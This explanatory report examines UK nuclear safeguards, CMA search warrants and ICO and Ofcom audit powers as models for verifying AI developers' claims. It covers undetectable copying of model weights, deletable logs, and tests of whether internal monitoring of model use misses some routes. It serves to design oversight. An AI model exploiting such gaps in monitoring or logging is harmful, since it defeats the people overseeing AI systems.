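ONR had an average of 658 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025/26, ten fewer than the year before. According to an older parliamentary answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, 408 of its 671 employees were inspectors with experience in the nuclear industry. Headcount was 679 in March 2026, so ONR probably still has about 400 inspectors. Britain has around 35 licensed sites, so there are more than ten inspectors per site, although many inspectors spend their time assessing designs and safety cases. HSE has only about twice as many inspectors to cover a large share of all British workplaces.

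Nuclear operators pay for much of this work through fees. In July 2026, the government said in answer to a question that ONR could deliver its strategy with broadly its existing workforce until at least March 2028 (UK Parliament, *Office for Nuclear Regulation*, 2026).

The government is reforming nuclear regulation to make building faster and cheaper. A taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, reported in 2025 that the system was too complex and favoured process over safe outcomes. In *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, the UK government promises to complete the resulting reforms by the end of 2027. ONR already acts as lead regulator for some projects involving several regulators. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* gives autumn 2026 as the target for an initial merger of ONR with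 the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees the military programme. A Nuclear Commission to settle disagreements between regulators should be fully working by summer 2028.

The merged regulator is to have broader statutory powers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.K. releases new plans to speed nuclear deployment* (2026), but it is unclear whether these will include new inspection powers. Some of the changes need legislation, and the energy minister Michael Shanks said in June 2026 that a Nuclear Regulation Bill would come when parliamentary time allowed (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026).

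So far, ONR's focus on risk has most clearly affected what it chooses to inspect. At 12 former Magnox power stations, where ordinary industrial accidents are now a bigger danger than radiation, inspectors will concentrate on the licence conditions most relevant to decommissioning instead of covering them all. ONR has also used AI to help shorten its technical guides for inspectors by an average of 36 per cent. It acknowledges in its annual report that it has more to do before risk fully determines where its inspectors go.

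### How inspectors check nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections used to detect whether anyone has diverted civil nuclear material, for example to make a weapon. They are separate from nuclear safety and unrelated to the safeguards on an AI model. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, did this work in Britain until the end of 2020. ONR then took over under the Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019. A minister told MPs that the government had designed the new regime to be as effective as the old one, according to Westminster Brief.

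The operator must declare how much material it has. It first describes the design of its facility and how it will account for the material. The facility contains one or more material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator records each batch and movement, reports changes in its stock to ONR, and normally counts and measures the whole stock once a year. It then reports any difference between this physical inventory and the accounts.

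ONR compares these reports with the records behind them, such as weighing results, laboratory analyses and shipping papers. In some inspections, the team follows the material through the plant and checks at each stage whether the instruments are suitable and well maintained, the staff have the right training, and the operator understands the uncertainty in its measurements. Inspectors can check the physical stock by counting containers, matching their identity numbers and measuring a sample of them. Radiation detectors can often show roughly what is in a container without anyone opening it.

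Seals and cameras reduce the need to measure everything again. If an inspector measures a container's contents and seals it, an intact seal at the next visit is good evidence that the contents are the same. A camera in a store records whether anyone moved the containers between visits. Both devices make theft harder to hide, though they don't prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses such equipment at the British facilities it selects for its own inspections, and ONR supplies the IAEA with the country's nuclear accounts.

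The safeguards regulations are also changing. Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) describes amendments that resulted from a 2023 review and a 2025 consultation. They remove provisions for the transition from Euratom and provisions that do not suit British facilities, and clarify what operators must do. The basic method stays the same, with operators declaring material and inspectors checking it.

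### A worked material balance

The check on the accounts is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result would be zero if the measurements were perfect and no material were lost, but measurement errors mean it almost never is. The figures below are for an imaginary plutonium store over one year. The standard error is the typical size of the error in each measurement.

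| Item | Measured amount (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500.0 | 1.0 |
| Receipts | 200.0 | 0.4 |
| Shipments | 190.0 | 0.4 |
| Closing stock | 509.2 | 1.0 |

The material unaccounted for is 500.0 + 200.0 − 190.0 − 509.2 = 0.8 kg. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, so the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.0² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.5 kg

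A gap of 0.8 kg is about half the combined error and would be quite normal. The store could equally have appeared to gain plutonium. Inspectors would start to worry at two or three times the combined error, or roughly 3 to 4.6 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. A loss of that size would be more than five times the combined error, so the balance would almost certainly reveal it.

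The method is weaker at large plants. If every quantity were ten times larger and the percentage errors stayed the same, the combined error would be about 15 kg, and the loss of 8 kg could easily be mistaken for measurement error. Large plants therefore need more accurate instruments and more frequent balances, as well as seals and cameras.

A thief could also take small amounts over several years. In the original store, a loss of 1 kg a year would be hard to detect in any one balance. But each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so the errors in the intermediate stock measurements cancel when the balances are added together. After six years, 6 kg would be missing and the combined error would be only about 2 kg. This assumes that the errors are independent from year to year. A scale that always read slightly high would add the same error every time, so inspectors have to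 check how the operator calibrates its equipment.

Material accounts can also expose accidents. In 2005, staff at Sellafield's Thorp plant, which recovered uranium and plutonium from used fuel, investigated a discrepancy in the accounts. Using a camera, they found that about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing some 160 kg of plutonium, had leaked from a broken pipe into a sealed concrete cell. The leak had continued for months. A court later fined the operator £500,000 for breaching its licence conditions.

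### What would not work for an AI developer

The material balance works because removing 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves 8 kg less in it. But copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a later count of the developer's declared copies would show nothing missing. A claim to have deleted every copy is just as difficult to check, because inspectors can examine only the storage they know about.

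Copying may still leave evidence elsewhere. The weights of a large model are large files, so moving them can produce unusual network traffic, and storage systems can log who opened a file. But the developer controls most of those records, and an administrator may be able to switch off logging or delete the logs. Nuclear accounts are harder to falsify because the sending and receiving sites both record each shipment, and inspectors can compare the two records. Chips are more like nuclear material in this respect, since each has a seller and a buyer.

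The operator and the inspector also agree on what a kilogram of plutonium is, and they can estimate the error in measuring it. A developer's claim that it monitors all internal use of a model has no comparable unit. The company and an inspector might disagree about whether an automated test counts as use, or whether software that reads one request in a hundred counts as monitoring. They would have to agree on those definitions before they could measure how much use is monitored.

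Even accurate accounts cover only declared sites and material. Iraq ran a secret uranium-enrichment programme in the 1980s while the material it had declared passed routine inspections. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activity. Britain has its own version of the protocol. An AI inspector would face the problem of undeclared activity from the start, because a British developer needs no licence to train a model and can rent chips in another country without telling any regulator.

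The record-keeping would be easier to copy. Nuclear operators have to keep accounts in a form set by law, while AI developers choose which logs to keep and for how long. Parliament could require developers to keep scheduler records and access logs in a standard form for a fixed period, without first deciding how to license them. A yearly count can work for a store of plutonium, but a computing cluster may run thousands of different jobs between annual visits, so the logs would need to be nearly continuous.

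A regulator could also copy ONR's use of nominated site inspectors. Much of an inspector's value to ONR comes from knowing a plant well enough to notice when something has changed. OpenAI's embedded assessors could gain some of that knowledge, but the company controls whom they can speak to. Britain has only a few large AI developers, so a regulator with a much smaller staff than ONR's could assign a permanent inspector to each one. To do the job properly, the inspector would need a list of every data centre the developer used, and no British law requires the developer to provide one.

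## Competition and Markets Authority searches under warrant

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) often has to find records that a company is trying to hide, whereas nuclear inspectors start from records that the operator has declared. The CMA enforces competition law, not safety rules, but its powers to obtain hidden digital records are probably the most developed of any British regulator's. It uses them mainly against cartels, in which companies that should compete secretly fix prices, divide up customers or rig bids. The proof may be a few messages on the phones of people who know that those messages could end their careers. An official who suspected an AI developer of lying about a training run would have much the same problem.

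The powers come from the Competition Act 1998. Section 25 allows the CMA to investigate if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of competition law, usually an agreement that restricts competition or the abuse of a dominant market position. The CMA cannot use the Act's investigative powers without that suspicion unless it is helping an overseas regulator.

### From a written demand to a forced entry

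Under section 26, the CMA can send anyone a written notice that requires specified documents or information relevant to an investigation. The recipient need not be a suspect, and could be a customer, a bank or a company that rents out servers. Notices to foreign parent companies raise questions about jurisdiction.

Section 26A lets the CMA compel an individual to answer questions. Until 2025 it could question only people connected with a business under investigation, according to Financier Worldwide's *CMA's increased powers in UK competition law investigations*. It can now question anyone about a matter relevant to the investigation. If the CMA were investigating an AI developer, it could question an engineer at a cloud provider who had never worked for the developer.

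Section 27 allows officers to enter business premises without a warrant. They can require people there to produce and explain documents, but they cannot search for documents or force entry. They need a warrant to do either, under section 28 for business premises or section 28A for a home.

| Section | What the CMA can do | Advance notice | Judge's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Demand specified documents or information | A written notice with a deadline | Not needed |
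| 26A | Make a person answer questions | A written notice, which may require answers at once | Not needed |
| 27 | Enter business premises and require documents | Two working days, but none if a suspected company occupies or used to occupy the premises | Not needed |
| 28 | Enter business premises by force if necessary, search them and take material | None | Needed |
| 28A | Do the same in a home that has a link to a business | None | Needed |

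### The tests for a warrant

The CMA can apply for a warrant to the High Court, the equivalent courts in Scotland and Northern Ireland, or the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court for competition cases. Section 28, *Power to enter business premises under a warrant*, gives three possible grounds. Two of these are that the company has not produced documents the CMA demanded, and that officers have tried and failed to enter under section 27. Both also require reasonable grounds to suspect that the documents are on the premises or accessible from them.

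Cartel investigators do not want to warn the company by asking for documents first, so they usually rely on the remaining ground. It requires reasonable grounds to suspect both that documents the CMA could demand are on the premises or accessible from them, and that someone would conceal, remove, tamper with or destroy those documents if the CMA demanded them.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Competition and Markets Authority v Others* (2025) concerned three waste-management companies that the CMA suspected of sharing out customers in north-west England and north Wales. The tribunal held that "suspecting" requires only a possibility that is more than fanciful, and that there is no minimum quantity of documents. The CMA's own evidence suggested that the companies had made most of their arrangements by telephone, and the CMA acknowledged that some records might already have gone. The tribunal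 found it enough that emails, call logs and notes could still have survived.

The second condition is often easy to satisfy in a cartel case. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a secret cartel, a judge can generally infer that the business would hide the evidence. The cartel's members have already deceived their customers, and they risk large fines, claims for damages and exclusion from public contracts. Directors can face disqualification or prison. In the waste case there was also evidence that some of those involved knew their conduct was illegal or at least improper.

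A judge can refuse a warrant even after finding that the CMA has met both conditions. In the waste case, the Competition Appeal Tribunal granted all four warrants the CMA sought, partly because the suspected breach was serious and the customers included public bodies.

### One search from application to return

The CMA applies for a warrant without telling the company or naming it on the claim form, and any published court list shows only "An application by D" (the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction*). A judge normally hears the application in private. A CMA official must swear an affidavit that identifies the suspected breach, the companies, the premises and the connection between them. The affidavit must include facts that weaken the CMA's case, because nobody is there to argue against it. This is why the official in the waste case told the tribunal that documents might be missing.

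The warrant names the officer in charge and everyone who will accompany them. If the CMA wants to bring an outsider, such as a computer specialist, it must give the judge that person's name and job title and explain why they are needed. The warrant lasts one month. Officers must normally make their first entry between 9.30 am and 5.30 pm on a weekday, but can stay later or return on another day.

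On arrival, the named officer shows the warrant and an explanatory note to whoever is in charge. If the company asks for time to call a lawyer, officers will wait for a reasonable period if they think this appropriate and the company accepts their conditions. They will not wait for an outside lawyer if the company has its own lawyer on the premises. The company can also go to court immediately to stop the search. Officers will then delay the search for up to two hours if the company lets them stay in the building.

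The officers can then search, copy documents and require anyone to explain a document or say where it is, but they cannot make a company admit the breach they suspect. This gives the company more protection than the rule for HSE interviews. In an AI case, an officer with similar powers could ask an engineer where the company keeps its scheduler records and what a particular entry means.

Phones need special care because they contain so much private material. Officers usually want to image them, which means copying everything in their storage. In the waste case, the named officers promised to do this on the premises where reasonably practicable. They also promised to return a personal phone's SIM card within two hours and the phone within 36, unless the CMA obtained consent to keep it longer, and to take reasonable steps to ensure nobody was left without a substitute. Mills & Reeve welcomes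 these promises in *CMA sets the tone on searching and seizing mobile phones* (2025) but thinks many people would still find 36 hours without their phone unsettling.

If it is not reasonably practicable to sort a company's files in the building, officers can seize and sift them under section 50 of the Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001. They consider how long sorting on site would take, how many people and what equipment it would need, and whether it would damage property. After seizing the material, they must examine it as soon as reasonably practicable. They may keep irrelevant material if separating it would make the relevant material less useful as evidence. This exception could matter for a developer's database, where deleting the irrelevant rows might make the others unreliable.

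Officers have no power to search or copy privileged communications, and in competition cases privilege covers advice from a company's own qualified lawyers as well as from outside ones. If the officer and the company disagree about a paper document, they usually put a copy in a sealed envelope until the dispute is resolved. This would not work for a whole server, so investigators can instead search for the lawyers' names and set the results aside before the case team reads anything. In response to a consultation on its procedures, the CMA (2024) said that the right arrangements depend on the search, and that it normally explains them during the visit or shortly afterwards.

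Before officers remove anything, they must give the company a list of what they are taking and a chance to check it, unless that is impracticable. They can keep original documents taken under section 28 for three months. The CMA may "return" electronic material by deleting its own copy. The company can ask a judge to order the return of seized property, or to vary or cancel the warrant.

It may have to do this without seeing all the evidence that persuaded the judge. In September 2025 a tribunal refused to let a waste company inspect the material behind a search warrant. It held that the public interest in effective investigations outweighed the company's interests, according to *Waste Co. Loses Bid To Inspect Search Warrant Details* (Barnard, 2025). An AI whistleblower would have a similar interest in secrecy, because details in an affidavit could easily identify a member of a small engineering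 team.

### The refused warrant for a home

Section 28A covers a home only if it is used for a business or contains documents about one (*Part I Competition*). That would include the flat of an engineer who works there on a company laptop.

In October 2023, while investigating suppliers of chemicals for the construction industry, the CMA asked the tribunal for warrants to search three business premises and the home of an individual in Scotland. The tribunal granted the warrants for the business premises but refused the one for the home. It accepted that a business in a secret cartel might destroy documents, but to allow a search of a home it also required evidence that the individual had a propensity to destroy them.

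The CMA challenged this decision in the High Court. It agreed that judges should look more closely at applications to search homes, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. But it argued that the condition about concealment must mean the same in sections 28 and 28A, because both state it in identical words. It added that it could very rarely obtain evidence of a suspect's propensity at the start of an investigation. A lawyer appointed by the court to put the opposing case replied that the risk is narrower in a home, where usually only the occupier could destroy anything, and that a more minor participant might not pose that risk (Slaughter and May's *High Court rejects CAT's standard for CMA domestic premises raids* (2024)).

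The CMA won in the High Court. In *R (CMA) -v- The Competition Appeal Tribunal* (2024), Sir Julian Flaux and Mr Justice Butcher held that a person's position in the company, or the extent of their part in the cartel, may be enough to justify the inference without separate evidence of propensity. The High Court's *Sealed order* declares only that a judge need not *always* have this extra evidence, so each case still depends on its facts, and homes remain harder to search than offices.

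The tribunal had also ordered the CMA to release supporting material about the warrants, although nobody had asked for it. The High Court held that the tribunal had no power to do so. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the CMA may have to disclose more only if the subject of a warrant applies for information or challenges the warrant.

Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said remote working and electronic communication had made it essential to be able to search homes. Someone who works at home, including an AI researcher, may keep the only copy of a message there. However, most of what an AI developer's staff see at home will be on the company's systems rather than their own devices.

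A later case shows what can persuade the tribunal. In December 2024 the CMA searched business premises in an investigation of suspected bid-rigging for school roofing contracts. The managing director of one company told officers that he rarely came to the office, worked from home on an iPad and did not use his personal phone for work. He handed over his work phone, and later his iPad and desktop computer. The CMA then found anti-competitive messages to and from his personal number on other executives' phones.

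The CMA applied to search his home almost a year after the first search. By then someone had used the SIM card for that number in a new iPhone, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal reasoned in *Competition and Markets Authority v Another* (2025) that he might have kept his old phones, or failed to delete everything from them. His apparently dishonest answer was one of the tribunal's reasons for suspecting that he would hide evidence, and for concluding that the search was a justified intrusion into his family's privacy. The tribunal changed the warrant to reduce the risk that officers would arrive while school-age children were at home.

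### What changed in 2025

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 widened the CMA's powers from 1 January 2025. Before then, the CMA had to persuade a judge that relevant documents were *on* the premises, a test that worked poorly for companies that keep almost no documents in their offices. The 2024 Act changed the wording of sections 28 and 28A to "on or accessible from". According to Mills & Reeve, this covers documents in the cloud and on servers outside the United Kingdom.

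Officers can now also operate any equipment on the premises to obtain electronic information, and can require anyone there to give reasonable assistance. An officer could sit at an employee's computer, ask the employee to log in and open a file stored in another country. HSE inspectors can ask an engineer to run a search, but have no general power to operate the computer themselves.

Parliament also changed the law so that officers can require people to produce any electronic information accessible from the premises without first deciding that it is relevant. They can then copy or take what the named officer considers relevant, and use the power to seize and sift if they cannot sort the information on the spot. Two respondents to the consultation argued that the CMA's draft guidance on this point went too far, but the CMA replied that the guidance reflected the new Act.

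CMA officers might find that an AI developer's London office is the easiest place from which to reach scheduler records or access logs on a distant cluster. What they can reach depends on the permissions of the staff there, which the developer may have limited to a few systems, perhaps for good security reasons. If the developer removed those permissions after officers had arrived, the CMA could treat that as obstruction.

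The staff on the premises may also be unable to help. One respondent asked the CMA to accept that someone elsewhere might know more about the company's cloud storage, and that staff who lacked the expertise or access to help would not be obstructing a search. The CMA declined to give a general assurance and said it would judge each case on its facts.

The power to seize and sift previously applied only to business premises, according to the law firm Ashurst. Officers can now also take a laptop or phone from a home if they cannot reasonably separate the relevant files on site. Some respondents to the consultation asked what would happen if a family shared the device, but the CMA did not set a general rule.

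The 2024 Act also created a duty to preserve evidence. Anyone who knows or suspects that the CMA is carrying out an investigation, or is likely to, must not destroy, falsify or conceal relevant documents. The duty can begin before the CMA has contacted anyone, for example when members of a cartel learn that one of them has confessed. A company may then have to switch off automatic deletion. A similar duty would be valuable for AI, because developers produce huge numbers of logs and have an ordinary commercial reason to delete old ones. It would not protect logs deleted before anyone suspected an investigation, so developers would also need a duty to keep specified records from the start.

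The maximum penalties for non-compliance used to be £30,000 for a single penalty and £15,000 a day for a continuing failure, and these limits still apply to individuals. For a business, the CMA can now impose a fixed penalty of up to 1 per cent of turnover and a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of daily turnover, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Competition Act Warrant* (2025). A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore face a penalty of up to £100 million for hiding a document, or up to about £1.4 million a day for refusing to produce one. Intentional obstruction, or the intentional or reckless destruction of a required document, is also a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

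### Tests and demonstrations by large technology companies

The 2024 Act also gave the CMA separate powers over companies with "strategic market status", which means substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity linked to the United Kingdom. In October 2025 the CMA gave this status to Google for general search, and to both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms (Hausfeld's *2025 Year in Review*). The CMA can impose rules of conduct on these companies and open a breach investigation if it suspects that one of them has broken the rules.

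Section 74 of the 2024 Act allows officers to enter business premises without a warrant during a breach investigation. They must give two working days' notice unless they have tried and failed to do so, or they reasonably suspect that the company under investigation occupies or used to occupy the premises. They can require people to provide information and can take steps to preserve it, but they cannot search. The premises must be in the United Kingdom, but the information can be stored anywhere. Section 75 allows entry under a warrant, on grounds similar to those in the Competition Act.

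Section 69, which has no equivalent in the older regime, lets the CMA use an information notice to require the company to generate new information, including by changing how it normally operates or by performing a specified demonstration or test. Section 71 allows officials access to the company's premises to supervise this work. The CMA can also make the company name a senior manager responsible for the reply, and can fine that manager if they fail, without reasonable excuse, to prevent a breach.

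Section 79 provides for reports by outside experts, called "skilled persons". The CMA can appoint one itself or require the company to do so, and can make the company pay. The expert's role is similar to that of OpenAI's embedded assessors, but the regulator decides what the report must cover.

A power to require tests could be useful to an AI regulator. Suppose a developer claims that its software monitors all internal use of a model. The regulator could write a hundred requests that should trigger an alert, have staff enter them through different internal routes, and count the alerts. If the software missed every request from one route, the regulator would have found a gap that no existing document described. The developer could still prepare its systems for an announced test, so the regulator would want to choose the routes and the timing.

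The CMA could not use section 69 to run this test today unless the result was relevant to its work on digital markets. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with strategic market status, but that status concerns search and mobile platforms. When the CMA designated Google, it included the AI-generated answers in search results but left out the Gemini assistant. The CMA did not designate OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025.

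### The number of searches and the size of fines

The CMA rarely searches homes. Slaughter and May counted nine warrants for homes between 2017 and April 2024, little more than one a year, and A&O Shearman's *A cautionary tale* refers to reports of at least ten home searches since 2017. The CMA searches offices more often, and a single investigation can involve several searches. The warrants in the roofing case covered seven companies, and officers spent three days at the managing director's office alone. By comparison, HSE made almost 15,000 proactive inspections in one year.

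The investigations are also slow. The CMA searched car companies and trade bodies in March 2022 over suspected collusion on recycling old vehicles. It took until April 2025 to fine ten manufacturers and two trade bodies a total of about £78 million. An AI developer could train and replace several models in that time.

Fines for obstructing an investigation have been much smaller by comparison. The CMA fined the guitar maker Fender £25,000 under the old limits after a senior employee hid notebooks during a search. The new limits should deter large companies more effectively.

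### Suspected lies and routine checks

Competition officials could already have a reason to examine AI companies. In September 2023 the French competition authority, with a judge's permission, searched a company in the graphics-card industry, which supplies most of the chips used to train AI models. The authority did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Nvidia. The officials were looking for anti-competitive practices, but a chip company's sales records could also help to show how many chips a developer had used.

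The CMA might also open an investigation if several developers agreed to delay their models. Such an agreement could restrict competition even if its purpose was safety, and the developers would have to show that its benefits justified the restriction. Scheduler records might then help show whether they had carried it out. A developer that decided to pause on its own would not normally raise a competition problem. If it lied about the pause, the CMA would probably have no basis for a search under the Competition Act. The CMA also enforces consumer law, but a false statement about an unreleased model is unlikely to have misled anyone into buying something.

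Parliament could give similar powers to an AI regulator and make it an offence to mislead that regulator. Suppose a developer then told the regulator that a training run had ended on 1 March, and a former engineer produced messages indicating it had continued on another cluster until April. A judge would have reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and to think the scheduler records could prove it.

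The judge would also have to consider whether the company would hide those records. The secrecy of a cartel suggests that its members would destroy evidence. An inaccurate statement about a training run, however, may be an honest mistake, or its accuracy may depend on what the company meant by a "run". If the messages showed that managers knew the statement was false, the judge could reason as the tribunal did about the roofing director's phone. A search would be particularly useful in such a case, because private messages can show what the managers knew at the time.

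The same regulator could not use this ground for routine checks, because it would have neither evidence of a breach nor reason to think the company would destroy anything. Those checks would have to rely on notices, tests and visits that do not require suspicion.

A warrant could still support those checks if the company refused to cooperate. Failure to produce required documents is already a ground for a warrant under section 28, even without evidence that someone would destroy them. In a competition case, the CMA must suspect a breach before it sends a notice requiring documents. If a new law let an AI regulator send routine notices without suspicion, an unanswered notice could lead to a search, just as refusing entry to a nuclear inspector can justify a warrant to enter a home.

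The regulator would also need a way to detect lies. The CMA gets much of its evidence from cartel members, because the first member to confess can avoid a fine and its employees can avoid prosecution. It also offers informants up to £250,000. A developer that lies about its own training has no partner with a reason to confess first, so a regulator would depend more on employees, suppliers and inconsistencies in routine returns.

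## Searches and audits of technology companies by the Information Commissioner and Ofcom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data-protection law. In early 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former contractor at the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, gave it evidence that an app had harvested data from millions of Facebook users and that some of the data had gone to the company. An AI regulator would need this kind of informant. Cambridge Analytica said it no longer held any of the data. The ICO took 16 days to get into the company's London office to check, and another two and a half years to report its findings in full.

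### Sixteen days to enter Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had run the app through his company, Global Science Research. The app collected data about its users and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. After press reports in 2015, Facebook asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. In April 2017 Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed a certificate stating that the company had permanently deleted all of it.

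On 7 March 2018 the ICO demanded access to the company's office at noon on 15 March. It wanted all correspondence with Kogan's company, any data obtained from it since June 2014, and anything derived from that data. Dame Clare Moulder, sitting as a High Court judge, set out the correspondence that followed in *Dynamo Recoveries Limited v Alexander Nix* (2024). On 14 March the company replied that it held none of Kogan's data and offered to send the most relevant emails. The ICO put off its visit. The next day the company said it would send the documents within two weeks. On 16 March the ICO rejected this timetable and said it would visit on 21 March.

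The Observer and Channel 4 News published Wylie's allegations on 17 March. Facebook then began its own search of Cambridge Analytica's premises, but stopped when the ICO asked it to. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said such a search could compromise her investigation, according to Research Live's *ICO seeks warrant for access to Cambridge Analytica systems*.

On the evening of 19 March, Denham told Channel 4 News that she would apply for a warrant the next day and hoped to enter the company's premises by 21 March. The company's lawyers were still preparing their reply to the ICO's latest letter. On 20 March they offered an audit by the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg, or an inspection whose scope both sides would agree in advance. The ICO refused both because it wanted to carry out its own investigation without restrictions.

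The High Court heard the application on 21 March but adjourned it for two days, according to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (July 2018). The court granted the warrant on the evening of 23 March. Officers entered the building at 8 pm, less than an hour after the judge's decision (BBC's *Cambridge Analytica offices searched over data storage*), and finished at 3 am.

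The law explains part of the delay. To get a warrant under the Data Protection Act 1998, the ICO normally had to give the occupier seven days' notice, be unreasonably refused access, and let the occupier oppose the warrant in court. A judge could waive these steps if the case was urgent or if notice would defeat the purpose of the search. But the ICO had already lost the advantage of surprise by writing to the company, and the television interview gave four more days' warning. There was time to destroy evidence in that period, although the ICO does not accuse anyone of doing so in its reports.

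The officers did find servers that someone had disconnected from the company's systems. The ICO pointed out that it could not have examined these in the kind of on-site inspection the company had suggested. An inspector who relies on a developer's staff to log in and run queries would also be unable to examine disconnected servers.

Moulder was more sympathetic to the company. She thought press coverage had influenced the ICO's approach, and that the company had sound reasons to oppose such a broad and loosely defined search. However, she was deciding whether Nix had breached his duties as a director, not whether the warrant was lawful. Her judgment suggests that an AI regulator would get an answer faster by asking for specified records than by demanding everything connected with a model.

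### What the seized data could and could not establish

Denham's closing letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), lists 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. These totals cover the whole investigation, which involved a second warrant and many other organisations. The ICO's November 2018 report to Parliament, *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns*, attributes the 700 terabytes to seized machines, machines that people handed over voluntarily, and cloud storage. The ICO has not said how much came from the first night's search.

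Some of the devices were encrypted or damaged. At one location the officers found physically damaged servers, and specialists had to recover data from the individual components. Cambridge Analytica had also kept poor records of its own data, and its staff used several email accounts interchangeably, which left what the ICO called a digital "haystack".

Investigators tried to work out from this material how the company had used personal data, comparing datasets and computer code with emails, contracts, invoices and witness statements. This let them test several of the company's claims. Its marketing material claimed that it had more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The company's modelling relied mainly on widely available software, and its own staff doubted some of what its leaders said in public. The ICO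 also found no evidence that the company had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

The claim about deletion was harder to settle. Emails and interviews indicated that staff had searched the servers for Kogan's data in early 2016. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed the certificate, they ran scripts to delete more of it, including a database called "kogan_import" and files in Amazon's cloud. But staff were confused about how well this had worked. The ICO concluded in 2018 that the company had not deleted all the data promptly, and that some models built from it might have survived. Investigators also found copies elsewhere, though they could not always tell whether the data had come from Kogan's app.

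Alexander Tayler, the company's chief data officer, said under questioning in the later court case that "it's not easy to prove the absence of something". An AI developer that had deleted a model would have the same difficulty proving it. The ICO responded to this difficulty by requiring the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their data, the same kind of assurance it had been investigating.

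The ICO could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, the company had used in any particular part of an American election campaign. It had no complete list of the company's datasets, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) criticised newspapers for treating the closing letter as an official report that cleared everyone. It described the letter as a limited reply to questions from a parliamentary committee.

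Cambridge Analytica's British companies had already gone into administration on 3 May 2018, less than six weeks after the search. The ICO said that it would otherwise have imposed a substantial fine. It successfully prosecuted one of the companies, SCL Elections, for failing to comply with an order to give an American academic the data it held about him. The ICO had no power to compel Nix to be interviewed, but he was later disqualified from acting as a director for seven years.

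### Data-protection audits, warrants and interviews

The investigation helped persuade Parliament to give the ICO stronger powers in the Data Protection Act 2018. Under the 1998 Act, the ICO could impose an audit only on certain public bodies. Section 146 of the 2018 Act lets it send an assessment notice, even if it does not suspect a breach, to any organisation that decides how to use personal data or processes it for someone else.

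An assessment notice can require the organisation to let officials into its premises, show them documents and equipment, explain them, and let them watch staff process personal data. It can also require the organisation to help officials view information through a computer on the premises. If an AI developer said it had removed customers' conversations from its training data, the ICO could ask to see the filtering software at work and look for conversations the software had missed.

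The organisation can usually appeal before it has to comply. If the ICO has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or an offence, it can demand compliance at less than seven days' notice, or immediately, except at a private home. Once an organisation has received a notice, it is an offence to destroy or conceal the information in order to frustrate the ICO.

Schedule 15 to the Act provides for two kinds of warrant. A judge can issue the first if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or an offence, and to think that evidence is on the premises or can be viewed using equipment there. A judge can issue the second if an organisation has failed to comply with an assessment notice. The search is then meant to find out whether the organisation is following the law, so the ICO does not have to show that it suspects a breach. This makes the second kind a better model than a Competition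 Act warrant for verifying what AI developers say.

The ICO must give seven days' notice before it asks for a warrant, unless the case is urgent or notice would defeat the object of the search. Parliament kept this basic procedure, which also applied to Cambridge Analytica. An official who fears that a developer will delete its logs has to persuade the judge to waive the notice, preferably before writing to the company.

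The ICO began issuing assessment notices soon after it gained the power to do so. By November 2018 it had sent them to the credit reference agencies Experian, Equifax and Callcredit and to three companies that trade in personal data. It later audited the main political parties. These audits were useful checks on large databases, but they covered only compliance with data-protection law.

Interviews remained a weakness, because an assessment notice can only require a company to make available staff who are willing to talk. Denham had asked Parliament for the power to compel testimony in 2018 (Simmons & Simmons' *Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and the ICO*), and Parliament provided it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. If the ICO suspects a breach or an offence, it can now send an interview notice to anyone who works for the organisation or helps to manage it, or who used to. Knowingly or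 recklessly giving a false answer to a material question is an offence. The Act restricts the use of answers against the person who gives them, as other British statutes do.

The 2025 Act also lets the ICO use an assessment notice to require a report from an outside expert. The organisation normally nominates the expert, but the ICO must approve the choice and can appoint someone else if it finds no nominee suitable. The organisation pays for the report. This could save the ICO from hiring a specialist for a single case if an AI developer used its own unusual software.

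### Ofcom's power to watch software in operation

Ofcom regulates social media, search engines and some other online services under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, and it can require a company to show it how a system behaves while it is running. That power would have been useful at Cambridge Analytica, where investigators had to reconstruct software from what was left of it.

Section 100 of the Act allows Ofcom to demand information it needs for its online safety work, or to decide whether to take action. Ofcom does not need to suspect wrongdoing, but the demand must be proportionate. The notice must state what Ofcom wants, why it wants it and the consequences of not complying. Ofcom can also require the recipient to generate new information, for instance by running a test, much as the CMA can in digital markets.

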